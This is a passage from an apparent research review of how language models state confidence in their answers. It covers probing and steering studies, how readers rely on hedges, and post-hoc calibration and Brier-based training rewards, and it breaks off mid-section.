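The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions. This is partly because nearly all the numbers are above 90, too close together to give much of a ranking.

The models' decisions to answer or pass contradict their stated confidence more plainly. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering scores $p - 2(1-p)$ points on average, which is better than passing when $p$ is above 2/3. At 90%, the average is 0.7 points. But the models passed on 27% of the questions where they stated 90% confidence or more. Either the stated confidence was too high or it had little to do with the decision.

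Formats agree better in other experiments. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that the overconfidence persisted when the researchers reworded the request, and that the average shifted by less than 0.10 in four of five models. This does not contradict the low correlations, because the ranking of individual answers can change while the average stays the same. *Calibration Is Not Enough* compared scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100% and verbal expressions, and found that larger models gave more stable ratings.

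Even a large model may give a usable confidence signal in one format but not in another. Gemma 4's numerical confidence ratings on MMLU-Pro were almost all 100, but its choices from the ten-phrase scale varied enough for Kumaran to analyse them. A designer who had measured the positive predictive value of "90% confident" therefore couldn't assume that "highly likely" had the same value.

### What stated confidence predicts

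*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what confidence ratings track if they don't closely track correctness. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The first prompt did not mention this second step.

Four models, including GPT-4o, answered without long reasoning. Their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated in phrases and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated in numbers. Token probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.80 on the same questions. The ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average over 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and format.

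This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a model withheld every answer rated below some cutoff, the rating would predict the decision perfectly even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran subtracted the part of the phrase ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). So a rating seems to reflect a tendency to stand by the answer, separate from the evidence for it. This conclusion depends on token probabilities being a good proxy for that evidence.

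Stated confidence contains some information about correctness. Across all of Kumaran's tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, or a d′ of about 0 to 1.0 under the normal-curve assumptions. For models that reason at length, the ratings did better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons, probably because the probability of one final token reflects little of a long chain of reasoning. In LifeEval, the reasoning models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

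In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, even the small models' stated confidence gave some information about whether their answers were correct. On 842 questions with an accuracy of 28%, a constant rating would have a Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better). The five confidence labels scored 0.17 after the researchers converted them into probabilities, and agreement among ten repeated answers scored 0.15. But the researchers did the conversion separately for each model and test, so part of the labels' advantage over a constant rating comes from differences in test difficulty rather than from the models' stated confidence.

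### Accuracy and confidence inside the model

A model's stated confidence could be inaccurate because the model has no information about its accuracy, or because that information doesn't affect what it writes. Miao and Ungar looked for evidence in the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to try to predict something, in this case how often the model gets a question right. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

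They applied the probe to the model's activations after the model had read a question but before it answered, and compared the probe's output with the share of 50 attempts at the question that were right. In one Qwen model, the correlation was 0.80. Right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart on the probe's scale, similar to the chemical plant's d′ of 1.7. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

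The two probes pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular, so the probes were about as similar as chance would produce. Comparing sets of ten directions for each quantity gave the same result.

When Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, directions they found by another method became opposed, with a similarity of −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". But they asked for the rating first and measured the activations before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't be the cause. The cause may be the combination of two tasks in one prompt.

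They then changed the stated confidence by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text. For Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, the average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% when they subtracted the confidence direction and 99% when they added it. Finally, they used the accuracy probe to choose the amount of steering for each question, so that the stated confidence would match the probe's prediction. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.15 to 0.04 in the Llama model, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen.

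Because the steered number depends on a probe that reads the activations before there is an answer, it can indicate that a question is hard, but not that a particular answer is wrong. Each reported number is also an average of 50 ratings. A designer with access to the activations could instead set thresholds directly on the probe's output and leave the wording unchanged.

### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

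In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a model produce the high confidence numbers, using two models of 3 billion parameters each. After a model answered a question wrongly, they asked for its confidence and measured how strongly it favoured high numbers (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30). They then replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one and measured again. In many cases, the preference for high numbers collapsed, and the researchers traced which components caused the difference.

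Most of the effect came from a small group of components in the middle and later layers, which were largely the same across different sets of questions. The researchers selected the 3,000 most important connections between components, less than 0.6% of the total, and found that removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

As a control, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the wrong answer with a different wrong one or with an unrelated phrase. For a question about someone's occupation, for example, they replaced "architect" with "priest" or "board game". The preference for high numbers fell by nearly the same amount each time, so these components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model itself has answered, whether or not it is true. This fits the higher ratings that models give to answers in the assistant's message.

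Steering ten of these components reduced ECE on a set of trivia questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the Llama model. But a lower ECE was not always an improvement. Replacing the Llama components' activations with an average reduced ECE to 0.018 and gave a Brier score of 0.161, while moderate steering gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. The stronger intervention apparently removed some of the information that separated right answers from wrong ones. A simple correction fitted to the model's past ratings achieved a lower ECE than either intervention in all four reported comparisons, so the work is more useful for explaining miscalibration than for correcting it.

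### Why training favours certainty

The way developers score answers can reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above 0, even if it is only 0.05. Training with this score makes guesses more likely and admissions of ignorance rarer. Developers also favor guessing when they choose between versions of a model by their accuracy on standard tests.

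A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing score worse on average than passing, as it did in the experiment with the option to pass when $p$ was below 2/3.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong explains why a model guesses, but not why it states 95% confidence in the guess, because stated confidence doesn't affect the score. Human preferences may be the reason. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer responses that sound confident, training on their ratings will raise stated confidence whether or not accuracy improves.

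Comparisons of models before and after post-training give this some support. In Miao and Ungar's tests, Llama's average stated confidence was between 19% and 52% before instruction tuning, depending on the questions, and 88% afterwards. Qwen's rose from about 60% to 88%, but Mistral's showed no clear increase. These figures are rough, because the paper gives different averages for the same untuned model on the same test (48.5% and 18.7% for Llama on MMLU). None of these comparisons separates the effect of people's preferences from that of the other steps of post-training.

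Reasoning models gave much better probability estimates in LifeEval, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions. A model may therefore get better at stating a probability on request while getting worse at withholding an answer unprompted.

### From small models to frontier models

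Researchers need a model's weights to probe and steer it, so most of this evidence about causes comes from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and found a similar group of components, but that is still a small model from the same family.

In Kumaran's work on Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, a probe of the model's activations just after it answered predicted whether it would later pass on or withhold the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Steering along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers. Like the smaller studies, this work found that stated confidence and correctness are largely separate inside the model. Its results differ from theirs on how much information about correctness the activations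 contain, although the tests and probes were also different.

Small models are a poor guide to how the largest ones behave. Small models typically give confidence ratings in the 90s for nearly every question, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale on ConfidenceBench. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites earlier work by its author that classed stated confidence as invalid in all seven frontier models tested, so the result depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the questions. Nobody outside the companies that build these models can check whether the better ratings come from a closer link between accuracy and stated confidence inside the model, or from training that taught the model which kinds of question deserve a low rating. Improvement from such training would be more likely to fail on unfamiliar questions.

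## How people act on stated confidence

Calibrated confidence is useful only if readers understand it and act on it. Most experiments with readers test short phrases such as "I'm not sure", because chatbots write prose and rarely show a number. These phrases clearly affect what readers believe and do. But readers are poor at telling from a model's text which answers are right, and few experiments have let them learn how often answers with a given phrase are right.

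### What readers do with "I'm fairly sure"

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people to choose between relying on an imaginary AI assistant's answer and looking it up later. Each question asked for a capital city that few people know. Participants saw only the opening words of each reply, which expressed a level of confidence but did not name the city. They relied on the assistant nearly 90% of the time after phrases of certainty, about 10% of the time after phrases of doubt, and 68% of the time after "I'm fairly sure".

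Participants disagreed about in-between phrases such as "fairly sure", with some relying on them and others not. The experiment could not show who was right, because there was no record of how often "fairly sure" answers were correct. An operator who is unsure whether to rely on an amber light can find out how often amber alarms are correct.

Participants also relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", nearly 90% of the time. An unhedged answer therefore works like the top stage of a display, even though it includes no statement of confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that nine models from 2023 expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their replies unless the prompt encouraged it. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt. Newer models get more questions right, but readers may still treat an unhedged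 answer as a confident one.

Readers' reactions can also shape what models write. Zhou and colleagues examined pairs of texts that developers use for training, in which people had marked the text they preferred. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the preferred ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so people seem to dislike doubt rather than favour certainty. A reward model, which scores responses during training, had learned a much stronger bias against doubt from such data. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for phrases of certainty and −1.86 for phrases of doubt. Training with these scores would push a model towards plain statements, which readers take as certain.

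### The confidence readers infer from an explanation

A chatbot usually explains its answers, and the explanations might help readers judge them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities, using P(True) for the trivia, but did not show it to participants.

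The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Under the normal-curve assumptions, these values correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the participants. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do reliably better.

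Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues included enough low-confidence questions to cover the whole range of confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions in the final sets correctly. A participant who expected a model's usual accuracy would therefore have been too confident. But this can't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

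In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the phrase and the answer. Participants' confidence rose as the phrase expressed more certainty. It also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase and the answer.

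Steyvers and colleagues assigned the phrases regardless of the models' internal confidence, so an answer marked "I am sure" was no more likely to be right than one marked "I am not sure". To estimate the effect of matching the words to internal confidence, they set two thresholds on that confidence, as a designer would for a three-stage alarm, and kept only the judgements where the phrase happened to match the confidence band. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than they were with the models' default explanations.

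This was a simulation using data the researchers already had. No participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its internal confidence, so nobody could learn that the phrases were informative. The real effect could be larger than the simulated one, or smaller if people saw several confident answers that turned out to be wrong.

Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants' own answers were no more accurate in the matched subset. Across all these experiments, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little without a better alternative, and when participants chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

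### Hedges that make people check

A warning is more useful to readers who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. Half of the answers shown to one group began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and half of those shown to another began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

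| Group | Agreed with the system's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who saw no AI answers did at least as well as the other groups. But the researchers deliberately chose questions that the system often got wrong, so this result is weak evidence of how useful such systems are in general.

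The hedges improved accuracy even though the researchers placed them at random, and hedged and unhedged answers were both right about half the time. The hedges worked by making people check more answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Checking helps more when the system is wrong than it hurts when the system is right. In an exploratory analysis, first-person hedges raised participants' accuracy from 44% to 52% when the system was wrong, and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the system was right.

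The hedges may also have made people warier of the system as a whole. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants who had seen first-person hedges elsewhere answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. A graded alarm, by contrast, is meant to direct checking towards the doubtful cases and save effort on the others.

Of the 186 participants who saw the hedges, 102 thought they meant the system had been unable to answer the question properly. A few thought the hedges were there to protect the system's makers from liability or to make it seem more human. People who see a hedge as a legal disclaimer have little reason to check the answer.

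Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, which draws on this experiment, recommends testing such wording with a system's users because the wording can backfire. One of its examples is "I am 60% confident that...". Kim and colleagues did not test numbers, which state confidence more exactly than "I'm not sure".

### Physicians and supporting citations

Most of these participants knew little about the questions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone and could change each answer after seeing one from CORA, a language-model system that searches and cites medical texts. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

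CORA did not state its confidence, but the physicians rated whether its citations supported its answers, and these ratings worked much like a two-stage grade. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found at least one supporting citation, and on 66% of the others.

Physicians whose first answer was wrong switched to a right answer from CORA 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. Perceived support had a similar effect when CORA was wrong. Physicians whose first answer was right kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they didn't think a citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases if they did.

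Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk, though anyone who follows a useful signal will sometimes make an error by doing so. In 144 cases, the physician saw support and either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first. CORA was right in 121 of these, so switching every time would have corrected 121 answers and spoiled 23. The physicians actually corrected 93 and spoiled 15. Similarly, an operator in the chemical plant who obeys the red light repairs 2 good containers along with 14 faulty ones. The physicians' behaviour looks worse if giving up a right diagnosis does more harm than keeping a wrong one.

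The ratings also came from the physicians themselves. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have rated its citations higher, so the experiment can't show that the citations caused people to switch.

### Why words make weak labels

Professional forecasters had the same trouble with words long before language models. In the 1960s, Sherman Kent, who oversaw intelligence estimates at the CIA, argued that analysts should use a small set of "words of estimative probability" with agreed meanings. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US standard for intelligence analysis, now ties such words to ranges of probability.

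The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the sources. An analyst might call an attack "unlikely" because several good sources agree, or because a single informant of unknown reliability said so. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but the second judgement could change with the next report. When a chatbot writes "I'm fairly sure", readers can't tell whether it means the claim is probably true or the evidence is good.

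Without a standard for what probability words mean, readers supply their own numbers. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found broad agreement on most of them. The main exception was "possible", which some people place near 0% and others near 50%, so the average of 37% is close to few people's answers. Later research found that people are also less precise about negative words such as "unlikely".

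Even when people mostly agree on the probability a phrase conveys, it can differ from the one the writer intended. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, cite a survey in which the median for "highly likely" was 90%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* set 90% as the upper limit of its range for that phrase, so at least half the people in the survey put it at or above that limit.

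The language models that Sileo and Moens tested in 2022 had difficulty with such words unless the researchers trained them further. Newer models do much better. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number for each of 11 expressions. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people and closely matched people's numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Most of their other numbers were somewhat higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51%.

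The models look more consistent than people in the probabilities they assign to "likely" and "unlikely." If the two words were exact opposites, their average probabilities would add up to 100%. People's averages add up to 85% and the models' to about 96%. But a reader who takes "unlikely" in the ordinary human sense will infer a lower probability than the model would assign to the word.

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked what number that phrase meant. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. A display that used one of those few to turn a score into words would lose most of the information in the score.

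The meaning of a confidence phrase can also depend on the statement it is attached to. In earlier work by Belem and colleagues, models interpreted the same phrase as a higher probability when they treated the statement as true. People did this too, but much less.

These tests all measure how a model interprets a word, not how often it is right when it uses the word. A standard like ICD 203 has the same limit, because it defines what a word should mean but someone still has to count how often the claims come true.

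### Practice, feedback and known rates

In the laboratory chemical plant and engine tasks, the experimenters told operators how often each type of alert was right, and the plant's operators also practised with feedback. People reading a chatbot's answers usually don't have this help.

Zhou and colleagues came closest to giving readers similar practice. New groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with Marvin, this time with feedback after each one. Relying on a right answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1, and looking the answer up scored 0. Players could therefore expect to gain points by relying on any phrase that accompanied right answers more than half the time.

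In one version, phrases of certainty always came with right answers and phrases of doubt always with wrong ones. Participants relied on phrases of certainty 94% of the time in the early rounds and 99% after about 20 rounds, while reliance on phrases of doubt fell from 7% to about 1%. So ordinary words can work as labels when their meaning is stable and readers find out whether the answers were right. But these labels were perfect, with PPVs of 1 and 0, so participants never faced the harder task that people face with graded alarms, such as deciding what to do with a phrase that came with right answers 70% of the time.

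In another version, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds came with phrases of certainty, so 66% of the confident answers in those rounds were right. Under these scoring rules, the best policy was to rely on all of the confident answers, since well over half were right. Participants relied on only 81% of them, yet Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance. Participants made the correct decision 76% of the time in those rounds. The best policy based on wording alone would have given 75% if half of Marvin's early answers were right, as in the game as a whole.

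In the last 30 rounds, Marvin's phrases were perfectly reliable again, but participants decided correctly only 86% of the time. Those who had instead seen five right answers with phrases of doubt recovered fully, reaching 98%. Probability matching could explain part of the lasting loss. Someone who relied on confident phrases about as often as those phrases had been right so far would decide correctly in roughly 85% of these later rounds. The early errors would then have a cry-wolf effect, in which people remain wary of a signal after it becomes reliable. However, the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones.

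Outside the laboratory, a reader may not learn that an answer was wrong until much later, if at all. Readers also have far more phrases to learn than an alarm has colours. Zhou and colleagues catalogued 76 expressions of certainty and 105 of doubt in the models' replies. Seeing each of them just 16 times, with feedback, would take nearly 2,900 answers. Readers presumably group similar phrases, but they have to guess which ones the model uses in the same way.

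Feedback may change people's reported trust in a system more than their reliance on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice. In the one that deliberately introduced errors, people's reported trust fell more than their reliance did. None of the six formally tested whether people's reliance matched the system's accuracy. Similarly, in the experiments with the aid for identifying soldiers, design changes affected trust but generally not reliance.

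Operators use graded alarms well in some tasks when they know how often each level is right. Telling people how reliable an aid was improved their reliance on it, and feedback can teach readers to use phrases that are perfectly reliable. These findings suggest but do not establish that chatbot readers discriminate poorly because they don't know how reliable each phrase is and lack practice. The reader experiments also differ from the alarm experiments in other ways. Unlike an amber light, a chatbot's reply contains an argument that can persuade people, and many of the questions were too hard for participants to judge for themselves. To separate these explanations, researchers could show two groups the same answers with the same phrases and tell only one group how often each phrase had been right.

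## Correcting a model's confidence against its record

Readers could use a model's stated confidence more like a graded alarm if they knew how often answers at each level had been right. A designer can measure this by testing the model on questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right at each confidence level. The designer can then replace the model's stated number with the measured rate, a method called post-hoc calibration, which leaves the model unchanged. Alternatively, the designer can use the same record of right and wrong answers to train the model to state more accurate confidence levels.

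### Relabelling 500 answers

Suppose a model answers 500 questions. It states 95% confidence in 400 answers, of which 300 are right, and 80% confidence in the other 100, of which 50 are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\frac{400}{500}\,|0.75-0.95| + \frac{100}{500}\,|0.50-0.80| = 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22$$

The designer now relabels the larger group 75% and the smaller one 50%. On these 500 answers, the ECE falls to 0. The Brier score (lower is better) improves from 0.25 to 0.20, slightly better than the 0.21 from stating 70% every time.

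The new labels leave the AUROC at 0.60 because every answer stays in the same group. If one picks a right answer and a wrong answer at random, the right one has higher confidence in 29% of cases, lower confidence in 10%, and the same confidence in 62%. The larger group still contains 300 right answers and 100 wrong ones, all with the same confidence. A reader who needs answers that are right 90% of the time will find no such group, although these 400 answers used to be labeled 95%.

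Relabelling can still lead to better decisions. Suppose using a right answer gains 1 point and using a wrong one loses 2. The break-even chance of being right is then 2/3, as in the experiment with the option to pass. A reader who believes the original labels will use all 500 answers and gain 50 points. With the new labels, the reader will use only the larger group and gain 100 points.

### From two labels to a whole scale

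This way of relabelling is called histogram binning. *Local Calibration* (2021) describes it as sorting answers into bins by confidence and resetting the confidence in each bin to the bin's measured accuracy. But a model that can state any whole number from 0 to 100 could fill 101 bins, and many would contain only a few answers. Other methods therefore fit one rule to all the answers at once.

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, $T$. It converts the stated confidence $c$ into log-odds, divides by $T$ and converts the result back into a probability:

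$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In the example, a temperature of about 2.7 turns 95% into 75%, as it should, but it turns 80% into 63%, although only 50% of those answers are right. A higher temperature would lower both numbers further, but neither could fall below 50%, because positive log-odds stay positive when divided by the temperature.

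This is a serious limit for weak models. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that if a model always states more than 50% confidence and is right less than half the time, temperature scaling can't reduce its ECE below the gap between its accuracy and 50%. Shen tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, school science and TruthfulQA. In 8 of the 22 combinations, the search for the best temperature ran up to its limit of 100, and the ECE was still between 0.09 and 0.28. (The limit applies to stated confidence. A token competes with thousands of others, so a high temperature can push its probability far below 50%.)

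Platt scaling adds a second parameter, which shifts all the log-odds up or down:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

With $a$ at about 0.71 and $b$ at about −0.98, this gives exactly 75% and 50% in the example. On the science questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model from 0.69 to 0.26, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.03.

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps rather than assuming a particular curve. It requires only that the corrected confidence never falls as the stated confidence rises. Suppose the model in the example had also stated 90% for another 100 answers, of which 80 were right. A larger share of these answers were right than of those at 95%, so isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give them all a corrected confidence of 76%.

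Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on confidence numbers from the two small models they had studied. They fitted each correction to half of the ratings and tested it on the other half. The split is necessary because histogram binning can always reach an ECE of 0 on the answers used to fit it, as in the example. PopQA and NQ-Open are sets of factual questions.

| Model and questions | ECE before | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram binning |
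|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Platt scaling did well in every row. Histogram binning made the last row worse, probably because some bins held few answers, so their accuracy was partly luck. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) avoids both histogram binning and isotonic regression because its sets of examples are small. But isotonic regression often works well. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), it lowered the ECE of stated confidence in 19 of 21 combinations of model and question set, and the two exceptions already had an ECE below 0.015.

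The same process can correct confidence expressed in words once the words are converted to numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents a phrase as a spread of probabilities, because readers interpret the same phrase differently, and corrects the average of that spread. Platt scaling again did better than the alternatives. The system then rewrites the model's response to match the corrected confidence.

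### What relabelling leaves unchanged

A strictly increasing correction keeps all answers in the same order. Shen proves that it therefore leaves AUROC unchanged, along with every available trade-off between how many answers one keeps and how many of them are wrong. Platt scaling is strictly increasing as long as $a$ is positive, which it was in all of Shen's cases. Isotonic regression can lose information by merging confidence levels. On average, it reduced about 20 distinct levels to 5, which is enough for a graded display, but in the worst cases it left only one, so a display could not distinguish between answers.

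The small Gemma model is a real case of calibrated confidence that barely separates right answers from wrong ones. It answered 26% of the science questions correctly, and its AUROC was 0.52. After Platt scaling, its corrected confidence must have been about 26% for almost every answer.

Better separation requires evidence beyond the stated confidence. *Pinocchio* (2026) includes a simple method that uses such evidence, a logistic regression that combines stated confidence with response length. This can change the order of the answers, because two answers at 95% will get different scores if one is much longer. It helps only if length is related to correctness for the model and questions being tested.

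### The cost of a record

Measuring a stage takes more answers than one might expect. To know its accuracy $p$ to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a designer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

scored answers from that stage. This is 163 for a stage that is right 88% of the time, like the chemical plant's red light, and 385 for one that is right half the time, like the amber light.

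The total is larger because not every answer falls into the stage being measured. If the 88% stage covers 16% of answers, the designer must score about 1,020 answers to get 163 from it. In the worked example, the 50% group makes up a fifth of the answers, so collecting 385 of them would require scoring 1,925 answers, which would take an expert about 320 hours at ten minutes each. With the 100 answers available, the true accuracy of that group could easily be from 40% to 60%.

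A correction can lower the average error with far fewer examples. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) corrected the token probabilities of five open models on arithmetic word problems in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 50 examples brought a large improvement. Harder sets of problems needed fewer examples because they produced confident errors more often. This model was right on 35% of the hardest set, so 50 random examples would include about 32 errors, compared with 9 on a set where it was right 82% of the time. Fifty examples are enough to show that a model is badly overconfident, but they leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on a 50% stage.

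Guaranteeing a limit on errors takes even more scored questions. Shen used 200 per combination to look for a confidence threshold above which, with 95% certainty, no more than a chosen share of answers would be wrong. Shen found one for only 3 of the 22 combinations when the limit was 20% wrong, and for none when it was 10%. The largest Qwen model got only about 8% of the science questions wrong, but 200 questions were too few to prove that its error rate was below 10%. Even for a single threshold chosen in advance, the proof would have required no more than 12 errors in 200.

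A correction fitted to a small sample can also worsen confidence that was already well calibrated. In Shen's results, Platt scaling raised the same Qwen model's ECE on the science questions from 0.02 to 0.03. This is the one exception to Shen's statement that the method improved calibration in every case.

The record also has to be reliable. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have had a perfect score. Some models favour certain positions, and anyone fitting a correction to those results would have mistaken that habit for knowledge. After Shen shuffled the options, the first one was correct only 25% of the time.

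### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Training can do something relabelling can't, which is to change which answers get high confidence. The usual reward for mathematics and code ignores stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

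$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A right answer now adds almost 1 point if given with 99% confidence and 0.84 points if given with 60%. A wrong answer subtracts 0.98 points at 99% confidence and 0.36 points at 60%.

If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p)$. This is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, where the expected reward is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A reward based only on the Brier penalty would not ensure this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

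A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it would bring the same problem back. An answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn −0.30 on average even with perfectly calibrated confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for scoring rules with a bounded penalty, such as the Brier score.

They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. After training, the ECE was 0.37 with the usual reward and 0.03 with the new one. With the new reward, accuracy was almost the same, at 62% instead of 63%, and AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50.

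On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 with the usual reward and 0.40 before any training. This is a clear improvement, but still about as large an error as that of the uncorrected model in the worked example. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new tasks often stays high, and that the model may still express high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

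The new reward also came with a prompt that told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. That prompt alone made little difference, lowering the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34 for the model trained with the usual reward. Without the analysis, the model trained with the new reward still had an ECE of 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens.

The researchers also trained a second model of the same size to judge the first model's answers. On HotpotQA it did slightly worse than the new reward, with an ECE of 0.07, and its AUROC on unfamiliar questions was 0.58, compared with 0.68. But in a separate experiment on mathematics, the second model was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.78 compared with 0.67). A separate judge may therefore work better on some tasks, if the designer can run two models.

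### Scoring every number the model might state

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the Brier score without reinforcement learning. After the model answers a question, they read the probability $q_i$ it gives to each confidence number $i$ from 0 to 100. The penalty is the average Brier score over all these numbers:

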